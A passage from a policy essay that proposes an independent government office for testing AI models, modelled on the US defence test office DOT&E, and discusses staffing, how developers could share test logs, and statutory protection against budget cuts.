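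A stronger objection is that a separate office would duplicate expertise. Developers already employ the people who know their models best, and the office would have to compete for the same few specialists. DOT&E's overstretched staff are an example of what can happen when an office can't recruit enough of them. Even a skilled outsider may miss things, and METR said in October that it wasn't confident its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

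However, the evaluator doesn't have to repeat all of the developer's work. The developer could build the best scaffold it can and hand it over with the logs from its own tests. The evaluator would approve the test plan, run the final test on a private range and publish the result. This would use the developer's expertise while keeping the final assessment independent.

Such an office would also need protection from its own government. Before the cuts, section 139 required DOT&E to have "sufficient" staff, but Hegseth still decided that 30 civilians were enough. A law for an AI evaluator could set a minimum number of technical staff or provide several years of funding at once. A minister would then have to persuade the legislature before weakening the office.
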